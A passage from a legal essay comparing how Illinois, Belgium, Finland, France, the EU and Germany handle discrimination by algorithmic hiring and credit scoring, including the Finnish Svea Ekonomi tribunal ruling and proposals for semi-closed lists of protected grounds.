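With only the Dutch list, they would have had to link these inputs to ethnic origin or another listed ground, as the auditors of DUO's score did. That would be very difficult in France, where official statistics rarely record ethnicity. Under the French list, they can challenge the inputs directly. The fund can answer that people with low and irregular incomes have more complicated claims, so mistakes are more common in their files. The dispute is then about whether that justifies the extra checks, and nobody has to prove the recipients' ethnic origin.

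### Zip codes in Illinois hiring

Illinois banned the use of a specific proxy instead of protecting a new group. Since 1 January 2026 its Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI in hiring, promotion, dismissal and similar decisions if the effect is to discriminate on a protected ground. The same provision forbids them to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected ground. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for these purposes.

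It is unclear how much the words about zip codes add. An employer that prefers nearby applicants could say that it uses zip codes to estimate commutes, not as a proxy for race. If a court then asked the applicant to show that the zip code worked as a proxy, she would need figures on how it affected each racial group. With those figures, she could probably rely on the ban on discriminatory effects anyway.

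An employer can also switch to another criterion. Suppose 300 Black and 700 white people apply for jobs, and the employer replaces a list of unwanted zip codes with a limit on commuting time.

| Reason for rejection | Black applicants rejected | White applicants rejected | Ratio of pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zip code | 180 of 300 (60%) | 120 of 700 (17%) | 0.48 |
| Commute of more than 45 minutes | 150 of 300 (50%) | 150 of 700 (21%) | 0.64 |

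Commuting time is a weaker proxy for race than zip code, so switching to it helps 30 Black applicants. Half of the Black applicants still fail the new criterion, but the ban on zip codes no longer applies. The ban on discriminatory effects covers both criteria, and both fail the American four-fifths rule. If Illinois also banned the use of commuting time, the employer could use the applicant's school instead.

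The French approach works better against such a switch, because it makes place of residence a protected ground and not just a forbidden input. A limit on commuting time disadvantages people from distant suburbs, so an applicant could challenge it as indirect discrimination based on residence. Neither approach helps someone whom a model rejects for a reason unrelated to any listed characteristic.

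### Belgium's list, opened and closed again

The closed list in Belgium's anti-discrimination act of 2003 was already long. It included wealth, health and physical characteristics, but not language or political belief. Opponents of the act complained about those omissions to the Court of Arbitration, now the Constitutional Court.

In October 2004 the court agreed that the legislature had no good reason for leaving the two grounds out. It struck out the list instead of adding them, so the civil ban on discrimination applied to any ground. Because the act let defendants offer an objective and reasonable justification, Belgium now had a fully open rule that also bound private companies.

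Belgium's open list lasted less than three years. In May 2007 the legislature passed new acts with closed lists that included language and political belief. The main argument for returning to closed lists was legal certainty, especially for private parties, who need to know what the law forbids. In 2009 the Constitutional Court ruled that omitting trade union belief was also unjustified, and the legislature added it.

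A closed list can grow faster when a court compares it with a general constitutional guarantee of equality. But someone has to bring a case about each missing ground, and the court has to find the omission unreasonable. Both are plausible for a ground such as trade union membership, but much less so for having a letter after one's house number.

The 2007 legislation also shows that a closed list of grounds can have open-ended exceptions. A company may treat customers differently because of their wealth if it has a legitimate aim and uses proportionate means. The strict exceptions apply to grounds such as ethnic origin and, at work, to religion, age, disability and sexual orientation. As in France, the law gives poor people some protection without making ordinary lending unlawful.

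### A credit refusal in rural Finland

In July 2015 a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused. When he asked why, the company first replied that it didn't have to give a reason. It later said it had relied on a statistical score from an outside service.

The man had no record of missed payments, and the company had not asked about his income. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* explains that the service scored people by how common bad credit records were among people of the same sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. Living in a sparsely populated area also lowered his score.

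Finland's non-discrimination ombudsman investigated for more than a year and took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. On 21 March 2018 the tribunal prohibited the practice and set a €100,000 fine, payable if Svea Ekonomi continued it. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* describes the finding as direct multiple discrimination, meaning that several grounds contributed to the refusal.

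The Finnish Non-Discrimination Act has a semi-closed list. It names thirteen grounds and then refers generally to other reasons relating to the person, according to Hämäläinen's (2020) thesis on discrimination at work, *Yhdenvertaisuuslaissa kielletty työsyrjintä muun henkilöön liittyvän syyn perusteella*. The named grounds include language and age but not place of residence. Sex has its own statute, the Equality Act. The tribunal relied on both acts, according to *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board.

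The open wording did not decide the outcome. According to AlgorithmWatch, the man would have got the credit if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish. Sex and language are both listed grounds, so either could support a finding of discrimination without the other and without his address. The EU directives would also have covered part of the case, since they ban sex discrimination in services.

The wording did matter for the address itself. Equinet quotes the ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, as listing residence in a sparsely populated area among the grounds, along with language, sex and age. France had to pass a statute to protect place of residence, whereas Finland's existing wording was broad enough to cover it. Without that wording, a Swedish-speaking woman from the same village who was turned down only for her address would have had to show indirect discrimination, and the ombudsman did warn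 that scoring by residence could disadvantage ethnic groups, as the Finnish news outlet MTV Uutiset reported.

The company's director told MTV Uutiset that the address was only one part of the score and that the customer had misunderstood its role because the company had explained it badly. The company planned to appeal but never did, so no higher court has considered whether the tribunal was right to include residence.

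AlgorithmWatch reports that the tribunal thought nobody's ability to pay could be inferred from where they live, even with statistics. That seems too strong, because default rates probably differ between areas. If they didn't, the scoring service would have little reason to use residence. A better objection is that the lender relied on group averages alone when it could have asked the man what he earned.

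### The proposal for a semi-closed safety net

Finnish law is close to what Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recommend. They want national legislatures to adopt, or keep, a general ban on discrimination with a list of example grounds that courts can extend. They think people should be able to rely on the ban directly against companies as well as public bodies. Like the ban on indirect discrimination, it should allow differences in treatment to be justified, without limiting the possible justifications to a fixed list.

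The general clause would supplement the existing, more specific laws. If an employer rejected a woman because of her sex, she would still use the employment statute, with its strict exceptions. The general clause would protect people whom the specific laws don't cover, or who have lost their protection because a company has found a way around those laws.

Gerards had already compared open and closed lists in a book about Belgium's 2007 laws. For discrimination law in general, she and Zuiderveen Borgesius prefer exceptions to be semi-closed too, with a few examples to guide companies and courts. They don't recommend this for algorithms, because a legislature can't write helpful examples that suit uses as varied as online pricing, predictive policing and medical diagnosis.

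Under their proposal, the resident of 83A would first show that the letter raises his premium. The court would then ask whether the letter reflects prejudice or crude stereotypes in a similar way to the listed grounds. If it were mainly a sign of poverty, the insurer would need weighty reasons for using it. If it had no such connection, an ordinary justification might be enough, such as figures showing that people at lettered addresses make more claims.

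They see several advantages in this. The resident doesn't have to connect the letter with ethnicity. Courts could gradually recognise poverty as a suspect ground. Someone like Alice, who always pays her bills, could complain that the company treats her like people who don't.

When a decision may involve several grounds, a semi-closed list with one general justification would also let a court examine the decision as a whole. Suppose an employer turns down a Roma man who is the sole carer of a disabled child. Ethnic origin, sex and disability may all have played a part, and closed laws often have different exceptions for each, so it is unclear which exceptions apply. The problem is worse if an employer would hire a Muslim woman or a lesbian but not a lesbian Muslim woman, because the disadvantage comes from the combination.

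Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius reject both simply adding grounds to laws with closed lists and creating a separate equal treatment law for AI. A longer list would still leave some groups just outside it, and courts might treat an omission as a sign that the missing ground deserves less protection. Each added ground may also need new exceptions, although France and Belgium reduced that problem by allowing a general justification.

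They reject a fully open rule partly because it would create uncertainty for companies, burden courts and give judges more room for their own biases. A rule without examples also does little to show which kinds of discrimination a society finds especially wrong. But they see some value even in trivial cases, because a series of them may reveal a pattern that nobody had taken seriously.

### How open is semi-closed?

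The proposal's effect depends on how courts read the final words of the list. If new grounds must resemble sex or ethnic origin, the clause may not cover a car model or a house letter, so the resident of 83A may still be unable to sue. If almost any criterion qualifies, he can sue, but the clause is then nearly as open as the rule that Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius reject. They say that courts should compare new criteria with the listed grounds, but also that people should be able to challenge a car brand or a postcode directly. These positions are compatible only if the comparison mainly determines how strong the company's reasons must be, rather than whether the court hears the case.

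Custers describes concern about Uber using a low phone battery as a sign that a customer will pay more for a ride. No legislature would list a low battery as a protected ground. It is hardly a personal characteristic either, so the Strasbourg court's definition of "other status" might not cover it, though a fully open rule would.

A serious objection is that companies would lose certainty. The joint proposal would extend the open-ended test of justification to many more decisions, though Zuiderveen Borgesius himself had criticised that test. Companies could argue that they would have to defend hundreds of inputs in every model.

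The change may be smaller than they fear. A company already needs a justification for any criterion that disadvantages an ethnic group, and without data on ethnicity it often can't tell which criteria do. Under the proposal it would at least know that it has to justify all of them. A court could also accept one justification for a whole model, if the company had tested its accuracy and the consequences for customers were modest. It would be sensible for the legislature to say so, since a small discount on shoes needs less justification than a refusal of credit.

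Excessive litigation is also less likely than critics suggest. Few people would go to court over €105 a year, though Belgium's experience with an open rule is too short to settle the matter. But people's reluctance to sue over such a sum also weakens the case for the proposal, because a right that is too expensive to use does little to change prices.

A semi-closed list probably keeps most of the symbolic force of a closed one, since it would still name sex and ethnic origin. New grounds would lose more of that force, because few people hear of it when a court accepts poverty as an "other status". The French parliament, by contrast, debated poverty as a ground and added it to the criminal code. A legislature could add grounds when there is enough agreement and leave the list open for the rest.

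No wording of the list helps victims who never learn how they were treated, as DUO's ten years of profiling under open-ended clauses showed. Svea Ekonomi's customer was in a better position because he knew he had been refused credit, asked why, and had an ombudsman who could investigate and bring the case. A general clause would make it easier for such an ombudsman to win.

### Rules for one sector at a time

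Zuiderveen Borgesius argued, in the same article that criticised the open-ended test, that any additional rules should be specific to a sector rather than cover all algorithms. A reason that is fair in insurance, where companies have to price risk, may be a bad one in policing or education. A rule for one sector can specify which data a company may use, how it must test its model and what it must show a regulator.

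Oxford Law Blogs (2023) similarly argues that traditional discrimination doctrine is ill-suited to algorithmic consumer lending, because cases that used to be rare and difficult, such as those about pregnancy and sex, will become normal. It recommends paying more attention to how the law regulates the loan market.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, goes some way in that direction. It requires lenders to assess customers using relevant information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. A lender that refused an applicant based only on his sex, language, age and address, without asking what he earned, would have trouble complying, and the applicant would not need to prove discrimination. Finland has also set up a register of people's loans and incomes, partly in the hope that lenders with better information will rely less on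 crude group averages.

The directive also prohibits conditions for getting credit that discriminate on the basis of nationality, place of residence or any ground referred to in Article 21 of the EU Charter, but lenders may offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them. Article 21 is semi-closed. If courts read the directive's reference to it as including the article's open-ended wording, the directive applies something very like Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius's model to private lenders.

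The weakness of this approach is that someone has to write rules for each sector. Credit and insurance already have regulators with staff who understand pricing models, but online shops do not. The electricity deposit would be covered only if the rules for energy companies happened to address it. Sector rules and a general safety net therefore complement each other, and the recommendation to keep specific legislation allows both.

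### German proposals on proof and enforcement

Germany's General Equal Treatment Act has a closed list much like that of the EU directives. Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh (2023) examine how the act deals with algorithms in *The General Equal Treatment Act and protection against discrimination by algorithmic decision-making*, a legal opinion published by the country's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency. They see weak enforcement as the greatest problem and want to keep the closed list, with one addition.

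The added ground is "relationships". Their example is an American program for predicting whether offenders would commit another crime, which took account of drug use and crime among an offender's family, friends and neighbours. The new ground would also cover purely statistical connections, even if none of the other people belonged to a protected group.

Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh say that this would preserve the closed character of the act, but it would do so only in form. A model scores nearly everyone by their statistical resemblance to other people, so Alice could claim that the electricity company penalises her for a relationship to strangers who drive the same car. Drivers could make the same claim about most insurance prices. The ground would open the list almost completely, without providing the example grounds that help a court decide how strict to be.

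Their proposals on proof are more distinctive. They would shift the burden of proof to the company once the victim shows that it used an algorithmic decision-making system. The company chose the system and has the records, so it should bear the risk that nobody else can see how the system works. They also suggest requiring companies to tell people when they have used such a system, since a victim might otherwise be unable to prove that it was used.

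This would have helped the dark-skinned customer with the €1,000 deposit far more than a longer list, because she would not have needed to find out which criteria the company used or whom they affected. But a company without data on ethnicity, like the British insurers, might struggle to prove that it had not discriminated. One solution discussed in the opinion is to presume that a system is fair if it meets a recognised standard, perhaps with independent certification. Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh are wary of this, since someone would first have to decide what the standard requires. A bad certificate could also protect a discriminatory model.

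They would extend liability to the software's developers. This would matter when a bank buys a score from another company and neither accepts responsibility for the result.

Finally, they want the anti-discrimination agency to have the right to obtain information and investigate, and they want both the agency and private associations to be able to sue without an individual victim. They describe some algorithmic discrimination as "victimless", meaning the people it harms don't notice. Individual losses may also be too small to justify a lawsuit, although together they are large. German law already lets associations sue in this way over environmental and consumer protection.

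Letting a public agency sue is more controversial, because the state would take one side in a dispute between private parties, and a small company would face an opponent with public money behind it. Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh think the lack of effective enforcement justifies this, but accept that it would be a major step for German law and that the agency would need much greater resources. If German politicians find that step too large, they could start with the associations, but an association that can't inspect the company's records will often have the same trouble as the victim.
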